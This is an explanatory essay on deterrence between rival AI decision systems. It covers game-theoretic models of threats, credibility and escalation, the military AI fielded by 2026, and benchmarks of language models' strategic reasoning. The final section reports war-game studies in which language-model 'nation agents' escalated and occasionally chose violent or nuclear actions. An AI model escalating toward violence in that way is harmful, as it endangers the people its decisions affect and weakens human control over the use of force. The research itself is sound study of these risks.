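# Deterrence between opposing AI decision systems

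## What does it mean for one AI decision system to deter another?

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the other side expect to lose more than it gains. A government can do this by keeping nuclear missiles on submarines, because an enemy considering a first strike has to consider that the surviving missiles could be fired back. For most of the idea's history, people made the decisions on both sides. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 study by the American research organisation RAND, examines what happens when some of the thinking on either side is no longer human.

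Armed forces now use software to flag possible missile launches, sort intelligence and propose targets, and in some weapons the software fires without waiting for an order. An AI decision system is software that detects, predicts, recommends or acts in a confrontation, with or without a human approving each step. If two rivals both field such systems, each side's software has to predict what the other's will do, and whether a threat works may depend on what one program computes about another. Mutual prediction might keep the peace, since a side that accurately foresees retaliation has good reason to hold back. It might also expose each side's weaknesses to the other, reward whoever commits first, and set off rounds of adaptation with no natural end.

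### The vocabulary of threats

A threat can deter through punishment, meaning costs that follow the act, or through denial, meaning measures such as missile defences that take away what the attacker hoped to gain. Compellence is the use of a threat to make the other side do something or stop something it has begun. A fleet deters when it warns ships not to cross a line, and compels when it orders ships that have already crossed to turn back. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) reports that American military leaders treat deterrence and compellence as distinct, while Chinese scholars tend to merge them. People who design software to sort a rival's messages into warnings and demands have to deal with this disagreement.

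Credibility is the probability the threatened side assigns to a threat being carried out, so a defender can fully intend to retaliate and still have no credibility. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a study of nuclear strategy, gives three conditions for a credible and effective threat. Both sides must be rational enough for threats to influence their actions. The threatened side must believe that the defender can and will punish it. It must also receive the threat and understand it. The study adds a requirement that people often forget, which is reassurance that the threatened side won't be punished if it complies. Without that reassurance, it has no reason to comply.

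A response threshold is the level of provocation at which a system responds, and a red line is a threshold that its owner has announced. Sacks's working example is a naval blockade of unmanned ships programmed to fire on any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance. That distance is the threshold, and it becomes a red line when the defender tells the approaching fleet about it.

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side sees an advantage in striking first or in rushing to build arms. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study of command and control for the British foreign ministry, defines it similarly, as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by a first strike or by escalating. Deterrence can succeed on a given day without stability. For example, if each side expects its own retaliatory forces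 to become vulnerable next year, both have a motive to act early, even if the situation looks calm.

### Three kinds of software, three degrees of approval

"AI decision system" covers machinery that works in very different ways, and the differences decide what a threat could possibly act on.

Fixed-rule systems follow conditions that engineers wrote, such as intercepting any object that approaches above a set speed from a given direction. Many automated defences work roughly this way, and they need not contain any AI in the modern sense. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that a Pentagon official made this point to reporters when the department revised its autonomous-weapons policy. Learned policies come from training, in which engineers set a score, run the software through many examples or simulated encounters, and keep whatever behaviour earns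 the score. A learned policy has a response threshold that nobody wrote down. The threshold is spread across the numbers inside a neural network, and the system's owners find it by testing. Language-model advisers, the newest kind, are trained on huge quantities of text. They summarise reports, answer questions and draft options for a commander. Their advice can change with the wording of a question, and even between runs of the same question.

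A second distinction is how much control a person has over the decision. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, set out the usual scheme in a 2020 article. With a human "in the loop", a person makes the final decision. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", the machine decides alone. Which arrangement a military can use depends largely on how fast the system must act. Software defending a network against automated cyberattack has to act before a person could decide, as does a tank's active protection system, which shoots down incoming rockets. A system that combines reports into a picture of the battlefield leaves time for a person to decide. Even then, according to the article, a person who cannot follow the software's reasons may be able to do little except agree with it.

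These labels are loosely defined. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, observes that governments have no agreed definition of "human in the loop", even for nuclear launch. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that the term remains unsettled in the American debate. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This excludes a program that picks a target and passes it to an officer for approval. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This view has some merit for deterrence,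 because a rival trying to predict a response cares where the choice takes shape, and that is often well before anyone approves it.

### Who holds back: the state, the commander or the software?

The Sasakawa article divides the new situations into humans deterring machines, machines deterring humans, and machines deterring each other. A different party weighs the threat in each situation.

When a government tries to deter an adversary's software, the effect of the threat depends on how that software makes decisions. Software that follows fixed rules cannot be deterred, because it doesn't weigh losses against gains, but the threat can still influence the commander who decides whether to switch it on and where to set its threshold. A learned policy will hold back in response to a threat only if the threat appears in its inputs and its training penalised ignoring threats of that sort. RAND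 researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals, especially signals meant to de-escalate. A language-model adviser can process a written ultimatum, but the commander still makes the choice, and the adviser influences it through what the commander comes to believe.

In Sacks's blockade, machines deter humans. A captain on an approaching ship must judge whether the unmanned vessels ahead will really fire. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells a similar scenario from Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, set during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In it, the American ships around Cuba carry autonomous weapons set to fire on any Soviet ship that breaks through. If Moscow had believed this, the decision to start a war would clearly have been Moscow's. The difficulty Horowitz sees is that Moscow might not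 have believed it. An autonomous ship looks much like any other from a distance, and Soviet leaders could have taken the announcement of the weapons for a bluff.

AI system A deters AI system B if B recommends or chooses restraint because of the response it expects from A, when it would otherwise have recommended or chosen attack. B's expectation comes from its opponent model, which is its internal prediction of what the other side will do and why. In a laboratory, researchers can test for deterrence by removing the threat, changing nothing else, and seeing whether B's output changes, and they can repeat this thousands of times. Nobody can rerun a crisis between states, which is why even human deterrence has always been hard to prove. When no attack comes, the threat may have worked, or nobody may have meant to attack.

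Even when AI systems make the decisions, the cities, soldiers and territory at stake belong to the state. The software has only a proxy for their value, such as a training score or a line in its instructions. If the score counts ships sunk but leaves out the risk of a wider war, a rival can completely deter the government while having little effect on the software's decisions.

### The basic deterrence game

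The logic can be stated exactly as a small game. An attacker chooses whether to attack, and if it does, a defender chooses whether to yield or retaliate. Numbers represent how good or bad each outcome is for each side, with no attack set at zero.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, defender yields | +4 | −4 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | −10 | −6 |

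We solve it by starting at the end, after the attack has happened. Yielding leaves the defender at −4 and retaliating leaves it at −6, so yielding is its best response, the action with the best outcome for it given what it expects the other side to do. The attacker can work this out in advance, so it compares +4 for attacking with 0 for holding back, and attacks. An earlier promise of terrible retaliation changes nothing, because keeping it would leave the defender 2 points worse off than breaking it.

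An attack by the attacker and yielding by the defender form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. The defender would much prefer another equilibrium, in which it has a standing rule to retaliate against any attack and the attacker holds back. The attacker would lose 10 by attacking, and the defender loses nothing by keeping the rule because no attack comes. But this equilibrium depends on the defender retaliating if attacked, which it would rather not do. Following Reinhard Selten, game theorists discard such equilibria because an attacker would expect a defender who is free to reconsider to yield, and so would attack. Software might differ from a president in this freedom to reconsider. Automatic retaliation is attractive because a program can keep applying a rule that its owners would drop once attacked.

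Certainty is more than the defender needs, though. Let *r* be the probability, in the attacker's estimate, that retaliation follows an attack. Attacking is then worth

4 × (1 − *r*) − 10 × *r* = 4 − 14*r*.

The expected value of an attack reaches zero at *r* = 2/7, about 29%. At 20% an attack is worth +1.2 and the attacker goes ahead. At 30% it is worth −0.2 and the attacker holds back. In general, the probability needed to deter is the attacker's gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. Doubling the loss from 10 to 20 lowers this probability to 17%, while doubling the gain from 4 to 8 raises it to 44%. Denial also lowers it by reducing the gain. If defences cut the gain from 4 to 1, a probability of 9% is enough.

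The attacker decides whether to attack based on its estimate of *r*, but the true *r* determines the average outcome. Suppose the defender would retaliate 60% of the time, while the attacker's opponent model estimates 20%. The attacker expects +1.2 and attacks. On average it ends up at −4.4 and the defender at −5.2, whereas both would have stayed at zero without an attack. Better prediction would have prevented this war, but it can also cause one. If the true figure were 20% and the attacker had estimated 60%, a more accurate model would have led it to attack.

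Deterrence also depends on reassuring the attacker that it won't be punished if it holds back. Suppose the defender's system sometimes mistakes peace for an attack and retaliates by error with probability *f*. An attacker that holds back then loses 10*f* on average, and the retaliation rate needed to deter it rises to (4 + 10*f*)/14. If *f* is 10%, that rate goes from 29% to 36%. False alarms are dangerous in themselves, and they also weaken the threat by making restraint less worthwhile.

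A defender could produce an *r* of 29% by choosing at random between retaliating and yielding with fixed probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. But if it makes the random choice only after the attack, it would still rather yield whenever the result is to retaliate. It therefore has to be bound in advance to follow the result, or the randomness has to come from something it does not control.

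Thomas Schelling, the American economist who did most to shape the theory, took the second route. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state can take steps, such as moving forces close together or raising alert levels, that create some risk of a war neither side chooses, and let the other side decide whether to go on sharing that risk. It need not claim that it would start a ruinous war deliberately. Brinkmanship is the competitive version, in which each side raises the shared danger and waits for the other to give way. Sacks quotes Schelling's condition that brinkmanship needs "uncertainty or anticipated irrationality or it won't work". During the Cold War the uncertainty came from people, such as a local commander who might act on his own or a third party that might drag one side in. Sacks adds the unpredictability of the code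 as a new source.

In the basic game, an unpredictable weapon does not necessarily deter. An attacker that cares only about average results acts on its average estimate of *r*. If it thinks the other side's system is equally likely to never retaliate or to retaliate 60% of the time, the average is 30%, and deterrence barely holds. If the 60% were 50%, the average would be 25% and deterrence would fail. Sacks grants that fear of the unknown might dissuade an adversary, but he concludes that demonstrating a reliable capability probably deters better than hiding it.

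Sacks's own scheme for the blockade separates two questions that *r* combines: whether the unmanned ships will reliably do what their owners intend, and whether the approaching fleet knows it. If the ships are reliable and the fleet knows it, the blockade is a tripwire, which Sacks rates the most stable arrangement because so little stays private. If the ships are untested but the fleet believes in them, the blockade is a bluff, which lasts until someone sails through. If neither side knows how the ships will behave, the result is brinkmanship. The worst of the four cases, at least in the basic game, seems to be reliable ships that the fleet hasn't been effectively warned about, because the attacker underestimates the chance of a response and then meets a near-certain one. Sacks has no data behind this classification, but it shows well enough why a machine's reliability does its owner little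 good until a rival believes in it.

States have long raised that belief without machines. Political leaders tie their hands by staking their standing at home on a response. They also sink costs by stationing troops where an attack would meet them, as the United States did when it sent an army brigade to West Berlin in 1961. Each is a commitment, a step that limits one's own later choices. Openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation could become another, and Sacks lists it as a possible signal of resolve.

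The basic game is simplified to one attacker, one round, and payoffs that both sides know. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what a government or a fielded program would assign to these outcomes.

### What militaries had fielded by late 2026

Military use of AI had by then gone furthest in intelligence analysis and planning. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reported in June that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, analysis and office work, though some efforts continued, including in the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The US military had used AI in its 2026 operations against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) connects that campaign, and the 28 February strike that killed more than 150 people at a school in Minab, with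 the danger of relying on AI assessments when nobody has adequately checked the underlying intelligence.

Automation has been more cautious in nuclear early warning. American systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results, Agahi reports. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for tools that link satellite, radar and other data. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces as head of US Strategic Command, said in August that AI was already present in conflict and could help adversaries shorten decision times and raise the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*.

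Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, describes the situation more starkly than Scharre and Depp do, with the American, Chinese and Russian militaries racing to bring AI into both conventional and nuclear command. His article argues for restraint and names no particular systems, so it is better evidence of where these militaries are heading than of what they already use. The two accounts can both be true, since a race in conventional command would eventually affect nuclear command.

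Autonomous response is best established in defence against fast-moving threats. For example, warship crews can set the Aegis system to respond automatically. Autonomy is also spreading to offence. The Lowy Institute's article describes both sides in Ukraine deploying drones with autonomous functions, and Israel supplying other countries with Harpy, a weapon that loiters before it strikes. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

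US rules on military AI were also changing. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase without a clear definition. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had proposed to clarify it and to forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft would not stop AI from helping to target such weapons, and in November Congress was still negotiating the final bill, Defense Daily reported. China and the United States had publicly agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep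 control of nuclear weapons.

No public source documents a case of two strategic AI systems deterring each other. Undisclosed programmes could exist, and the June memorandum calls for a classified annex. Still, governments and established analysts describe software that informs human decisions at the strategic level and acts alone mostly at the tactical level.

### What stands in for direct evidence

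*Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls the discussion "largely a theoretical and speculative endeavour". That is fair, but the speculation can draw on several kinds of material, each with different weaknesses.

Game theory can prove what follows from given payoffs and beliefs. The 2/7 in the basic game is mathematically certain, but it applies to real states only as far as they resemble the attacker in the table. War games put people, and more recently language models, in charge of imaginary forces and record what they choose, as RAND did for its 2020 study. They are good at revealing misunderstandings that no planner had listed, but they give poor estimates of probabilities because different players may produce a different war and the players aren't risking their lives.

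In markets, unlike in war games, software from rival owners interacts with real stakes. When two sellers' pricing programs learn to match each other's price cuts, each punishes the other with a financial loss. But these programs interact repeatedly and a mistake costs a day's margin, whereas a nuclear crisis may happen only once, with no chance to correct a mistake. Game-playing systems show how well machines can predict an opponent under ideal conditions that crises lack: fixed rules, a known score and as much practice as the designers will pay for.

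Military history provides cases with the right stakes, including real commitments, probes of an enemy's defences and false alarms. Agahi notes that several of the false alarms came from technical failures. The machines involved were simple by present standards, and a person usually stood between the alarm and the response. History has no example of a crisis in which the opponent reading the signals and estimating *r* was also a program.

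## What happens when two systems reason about each other's reasoning?

Some automated systems apply a fixed formula to the other side's latest move and act on the result, without predicting anything. In 2011, two such formulas drove the price of a textbook about flies above $23 million on Amazon. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, describes this in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

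Used copies of the book started at $35.54, but the two new copies each cost well over a million dollars, and their prices kept rising. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, enough to double them in three days. At that rate, a $135 copy would pass $23 million in 51 rounds. The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97.

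Each pricing rule made sense by itself. Profnath probably wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and set a price high enough to cover buying profnath's copy if someone ordered it. Neither rule capped the price.

### When reactions run away

Suppose one side always sets its level at *a* times the other's, and the other sets its own at *b* times the first's, where *a* and *b* are their reaction rates. Each full exchange multiplies the level by *a* × *b*, so the level grows without limit if the product is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. One restrained party is not enough to prevent a runaway. The bookseller profnath undercut its rival every day, and their prices still spiraled upward. Similarly, a military system that answers each rise in the other side's alert level with a rise 95% as large would escalate without limit against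 one that answers with 110%, because 0.95 × 1.10 is 1.045. Its owners could test it for years without finding the fault, because the fault also depends on the other side's rate.

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson had applied the same idea to arms races by the 1930s. In his equations, *x* and *y* are the two sides' armaments:

change in *x* = *k* × *y* − *m* × *x* + *g*

change in *y* = *l* × *x* − *n* × *y* + *h*

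The terms with *k* and *l* stand for fear, since each side arms in response to the other's weapons. The terms with *m* and *n* stand for the burden of the weapons a side already owns, which slows further buying. The constants *g* and *h* are grievances that would make a side arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Setting the first equation to zero gives *x* = (*k*/*m*) × *y* + *g*/*m*, so the first side's reaction rate is *k*/*m*, and the second's is *l*/*n*. The race settles if the product of the two rates is below 1, as in the Amazon case, and otherwise grows without end.

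An arms race that settles can still settle at a very high level of arms. If both sides have a grievance of 10, a burden term of 1 and a reaction rate of 0.8, each ends up with 50 units of arms. At a reaction rate of 0.9 each ends up with 100, and at 0.95 with 200. Near the boundary between races that settle and races that don't, small changes in how strongly the software responds have large effects on the final arms levels.

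### One step beyond the opponent

Richardson described his equations as an account of what people would do if they did not stop to think. A system that models its opponent comes closer to thinking, because it predicts the opponent's next move before choosing its own. But the opponent may be doing the same, so the system also has to account for what the opponent predicts it will do.

Level-k reasoning is the standard way to count the steps in this kind of reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason about the other side and picks at random or takes the most obvious option. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

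The usual illustration is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players average 50, so level-1 players guess 33, level-2 players guess 22 and level-3 players guess 15. Each further step cuts the guess by a third, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the experiment for money in Germany. In the version where players tried to guess two-thirds of the group's average, 67 people took part in groups of 15 to 18. Their first guesses averaged 36.73, so the best guess was about 24.5. A player who stopped at level 2 and guessed 22 would have missed by two or three points. Nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium, which would have missed by more than 24 and done worse than guesses at levels 1 or 3.

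The best depth of reasoning is one step beyond the opponent's. Each further step assumes a more sophisticated opponent than the real one, so it makes the result worse. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) gives average guesses from a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average. Game theorists averaged 19 and American high-school students 32.5, so the ideal guess was about 13 against the first group and 22 against the second. Knowing which group one faces helps more than being able to reason indefinitely.

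Nagel's players repeated the game three more times, and their guesses fell towards zero. They were apparently adjusting to the falling average rather than learning to reason more deeply. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps throughout.

The finding of shallow reasoning has held up well. In *On Players' Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) studied games with three options per player and sorted people into five types by how they model others and how well they find the best choice given that model. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) survey later experiments and report that most people take one to three steps of reasoning. They add that players with enough experience of similar games tend to learn their way to equilibrium, so level-k models are most useful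 where precedents are poor or missing. A first crisis between two automated systems would have poor precedents.

The level-k model rests on the odd assumption that each player believes everyone else is exactly one level below. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and his colleagues, a level-k player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels, in roughly their true proportions. The model sets those proportions with a Poisson distribution, which makes high levels rare, and an average of 1.5 steps fits data from many games. At that average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to be level 1. It therefore expects an average guess of 40 and chooses 27, while a level-2 player in the level-k model chooses 22. A level-3 player in the cognitive hierarchy model chooses 24. Extra depth matters less in this model because it barely changes a player's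 beliefs about the others. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) puts the two models at opposite ends of a scale based on how much weight a player gives to the levels further below it.

Both models also apply to the basic deterrence game. A level-0 defender retaliates at random half the time, so attacking it is worth −3 on average and a level-1 attacker holds back. But a defender that reasons at least one step ahead yields, since retaliating would leave it worse off. A level-2 attacker expects this and attacks, as does every attacker at a higher level. The cognitive hierarchy model gives the same result, but the level-2 attacker expects a smaller gain, +1.2, because it still puts the chance of retaliation at 20%.

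In this game, a bare threat deters an attacker that reasons shallowly but not one that reasons deeply. This casts doubt on the hope that smarter software on both sides will strengthen deterrence.

### Two targets and no resting point

Deeper reasoning converges on an answer in the guessing game, but it need not in other games. Suppose an attacker can strike a northern or a southern site, and the defender can protect only one. The attacker gains 1 point if it strikes the undefended site and loses 1 point if it strikes the defended one. The defender's payoffs are the reverse.

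Suppose an attacker can strike north or south, and the defender can guard only one. North is the obvious target, so an attacker that does not reason about the defender strikes there. The defender expects this and guards the north. An attacker that anticipates the defender's move strikes south instead. If the defender anticipates that and guards the south, an attacker that reasons one step further strikes north again. The attacker's choice reverses with each additional round of reasoning, so adding rounds never settles where it should strike.

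Only a mixed strategy, in which each side chooses at random, is stable. If the defender guards the north 70% of the time, the attacker can strike south and succeed 70% of the time. If the defender splits its time 50/50, the attacker succeeds half the time wherever it strikes. The defender could likewise exploit an attacker that favored one side, so in equilibrium both choose by coin toss.

More elaborate games can cycle too. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out that when players choose from a limited set of whole numbers, repeated best responses must eventually return to an earlier number, after which the sequence either repeats that number or cycles forever. In one game they built, five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for naming numbers at set distances from their neighbours'. Starting from 20, the best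 responses run 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and back to 20.

Cycles also make it hard to tell how deeply a rival is reasoning. An attack on the northern site could come from a system with no opponent model or from one that has reasoned through several rounds. Zhang and Sarkar find the same ambiguity in a bargaining game that other researchers had used to measure language models, in which a level 2 player makes the same offer as a level 0 player. A defender that wants to stay one step ahead needs to know the rival's depth, which a single observed action may not reveal.

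Cognitive hierarchy reduces the cycling. Camerer and his colleagues note that in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market of limited size, plain level-k players switch between entering and staying out as their level goes from odd to even. Players who expect a mixture of levels, as in cognitive hierarchy, respond more gradually, and the total number of entrants comes close to the equilibrium number. Two systems that each allow for several kinds of opponent are therefore less likely to cycle than two that each assume only one. Similar cycles can arise over months when developers retrain rival systems against each other.

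### Reciprocal fear

The two-site game is pure conflict. A crisis between nuclear powers usually isn't, because both sides would rather have no war. Consider two rivals who must each decide whether to strike or wait, with these payoffs to the side choosing:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Strike | −4 | −7 |

A side that strikes a peaceful rival loses 4 points, so neither side has a reason to start a war it doesn't expect. But if the rival strikes, striking too reduces the loss from 10 points to 7. If the rival strikes with probability *q*, the expected payoff is −10*q* for waiting and −4 × (1 − *q*) − 7*q*, or −4 − 3*q*, for striking. Striking is better only when *q* is above 4/7, about 57%. Both sides waiting is an equilibrium, and so is both sides striking.

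The threshold equals the loss from striking a peaceful rival (4 points) divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of striking when the rival strikes too (3 points). Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold by reducing that benefit. If a side that waited while its rival struck lost 8 points instead of 10, the benefit would shrink to 1 point and the threshold would rise to 80%.

Speed has the opposite effect. Suppose faster targeting software lets a first strike destroy more of the rival's forces, so that a player who strikes a waiting rival loses 2 points instead of 4. The threshold drops to 40%. Peace is still the best outcome for both, but a level-1 player, which treats its rival as equally likely to strike or wait, now strikes. Waiting is still worth −5 to it, while the value of striking has risen from −5.5 to −4.5.

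Camerer and colleagues show that in the stag hunt, every higher-level player makes the same choice as level 1. The stag hunt has the same structure as the surprise-attack game. In both, two players do best by cooperating, but each is safer acting alone. With an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, their model predicts that 89% of players make level 1's choice. The rest are the half of the random players who pick the other option. Applied to the surprise-attack game, the model predicts that 89% of players wait before the change in speed and 89% strike after it. Spending more computing power on recursion would not help, because each extra step leads to the same choice as the first. The result depends on what the designers assumed about a rival that doesn't reason.

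Schelling gave the classic account of this danger. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be glad for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether such fears compound, so that a small initial probability of attack grows through a "multiplier" like the one in economics. The arithmetic is the same as for the reaction rates above. Suppose each side has a 10% chance of striking for its own reasons, and adds to this 0.8 times the probability it assigns to the other side striking. Both probabilities settle at 10% ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 50%. This is below the 57% needed to justify a strike in the original game, but above the 40% needed in the faster one.

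That calculation assumes each side reacts in proportion to its fear, but a player who only compares payoffs would not. With the payoffs in the table above, such a player would wait if its rival had a 10% chance of striking, so the fear would not compound. Schelling asked whether rational players could still be caught in a cycle of growing fear.

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed one answer in 1993, called global games, in which each side observes the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose surprise is worth *s* extra points to whoever strikes, where *s* is 0 in the original game. Striking then scores *s* − 4 points more than waiting if the rival waits, and *s* + 3 points more if the rival strikes. If *s* is above 4, striking is better whatever the rival does, and if *s* is below −3, waiting is better whatever the rival does. Between those values, the better choice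 depends on what each side believes the rival will do.

Now suppose each system has its own slightly inaccurate reading of *s*. Because its rival's reading is about as likely to be higher as lower, a system that reads just under 4 faces a roughly even chance that the rival reads above 4 and strikes. At even odds, striking beats waiting by the average of *s* − 4 and *s* + 3, which is *s* − 0.5, or about 3.5 points, so the system strikes. A system with a slightly lower reading then faces the same odds that its rival will strike, so it strikes as well. Repeating the argument lowers the boundary for striking until the advantage reaches zero at a reading of 0.5. The same reasoning, starting with the systems that read below −3 and certainly wait, raises the boundary for waiting to 0.5. Each system therefore strikes if its reading is above 0.5 and otherwise waits.

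In the original game both systems wait, by a margin of half a point. When speed reduces the penalty for hitting a peaceful rival from 4 to 2, the boundary falls to −0.5 and both strike. Mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium, as it was when both sides knew the payoffs exactly. Slight uncertainty about what the other side has seen is enough to cause this, even if neither side is malicious or mistaken about the other's preferences.

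A system at the boundary reaches the same answer as the level-1 player because both treat the other side's choice as a coin toss. Crawford and colleagues consider level-k reasoning more believable than repeated elimination in simple games like this one, since real people don't carry out endless chains of elimination, but they warn that the two approaches can give different answers in more complicated games. Software could carry out the chain, but it would not start if both sides could see and trust a single reading, because neither would have to guess the other's reading.

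### How many steps language models take

Researchers have begun to measure language models' depth of reasoning in games of this kind. The results depend heavily on how the model learns about its opponent.

By default, language models tend to reason somewhat further than people do. *CHBench* (2025) fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to the choices of a range of language models and found that allowing more than three levels improved the fit only marginally, so it capped the depth at four. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which leading language models guessed about 18 in guessing games where people averaged 37. The best answer would be about 25 against those people and 12 against other models guessing 18, so the models reasoned too far for human opponents and not far enough for one another.

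These averages reflect memory as well as reasoning, because the guessing game appears in many textbooks that models have trained on. Zhang and Sarkar cite work in which models performed much worse when researchers replaced famous games with made-up ones. So for their August 2026 study, they altered three known games and invented the ring game, so that almost every depth of reasoning up to ten would produce a different move. In the altered request game, for example, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the rival. Level 0 asks for 70, level 1 for 68, and so on down to 50.

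The study tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to infer the depth. The table gives the share of trials in which a model made exactly the right move, from the weakest to the strongest of the four.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Depth inferred from 30 moves |
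|---|---|---|
| Request game | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Auction in which every bidder pays | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring game | 41–87% | 55–66% |

The models did well when given a description of the opponent. Much of the spread in their results comes from Sonnet 4.6, which computed each best response correctly but miscounted the steps, so it tended to stop one level short beyond level 4. In two of the games, the models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level, even though the histories in the table contained enough information to recover it. They usually came within one level of the right answer in the auction but were far off in the demand game. Accuracy fell further with noisier histories.

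The models' tendency to overestimate simple opponents matters especially for deterrence. When the opponent did not reason at all, the correct play was a single best response, but the models went several steps further. Often they had correctly identified the opponent as simple in their written reasoning, yet still played as though it were sophisticated. In the two-site game, a system with this habit would leave the north undefended because it expected a feint from an attacker that was taking the obvious route.

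The models did better when their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent might expect of them. Sonnet 4.6 was 40% accurate on those trials and 19% accurate on the rest. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned the models to reason this way. Camerer and his colleagues report something similar in humans, who sometimes take more steps of reasoning when asked to state their beliefs about other players.

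Teo's evidence suggests that some models don't revise their depth of reasoning during a game. He ran six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older open-weight family, in a ten-round game in which four players choose how much to put into a shared pot. People typically start by contributing about half their money, then contribute less as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and they didn't drop in the final round, when nobody could punish them any longer. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a level that suits the type of game and keep to it. His paper is a working draft by one researcher on one family of models, and he cites a benchmark of 25 other models that did turn selfish in the last round, so the finding may be specific to Qwen 2.5.

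People adjust their play to their opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), people played guessing games against language models, and those who changed their play for a machine opponent were disproportionately strong strategic reasoners. The paper also cites earlier work in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

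All of these experiments gave the models a known payoff table and a short list of legal moves. A government's software in a crisis would have neither, and language models have also made errors in forecasting their rivals' behaviour in simulated crises, where the payoffs are left to judgement. The laboratory results are better evidence of particular weaknesses, such as overestimating a simple opponent, than of how often those weaknesses would occur in real use. They also go out of date quickly, since a later model may count its steps correctly. That improvement would not change the surprise-attack arithmetic, because even a player that reasons perfectly strikes if its payoffs and its first assumption about the rival favour striking.

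## What have war games between AI-enabled sides shown?

Because a real crisis has no payoff table, some researchers have run war games in which language models lead imaginary states and can threaten and fight each other. These games are the closest available evidence of how one AI system would try to deter another, although the leaders, territory and casualties are invented.

The first widely cited example, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, had little to do with prediction. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, each simulation had eight "nation agents", all based on the same one of five language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated early on, that peaceful actions still outnumbered escalatory ones, and that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear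 actions. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025. But because all eight countries ran on copies of one model, it is hard to tell whether any agent was deterring another.

### Twenty-one crises between three models

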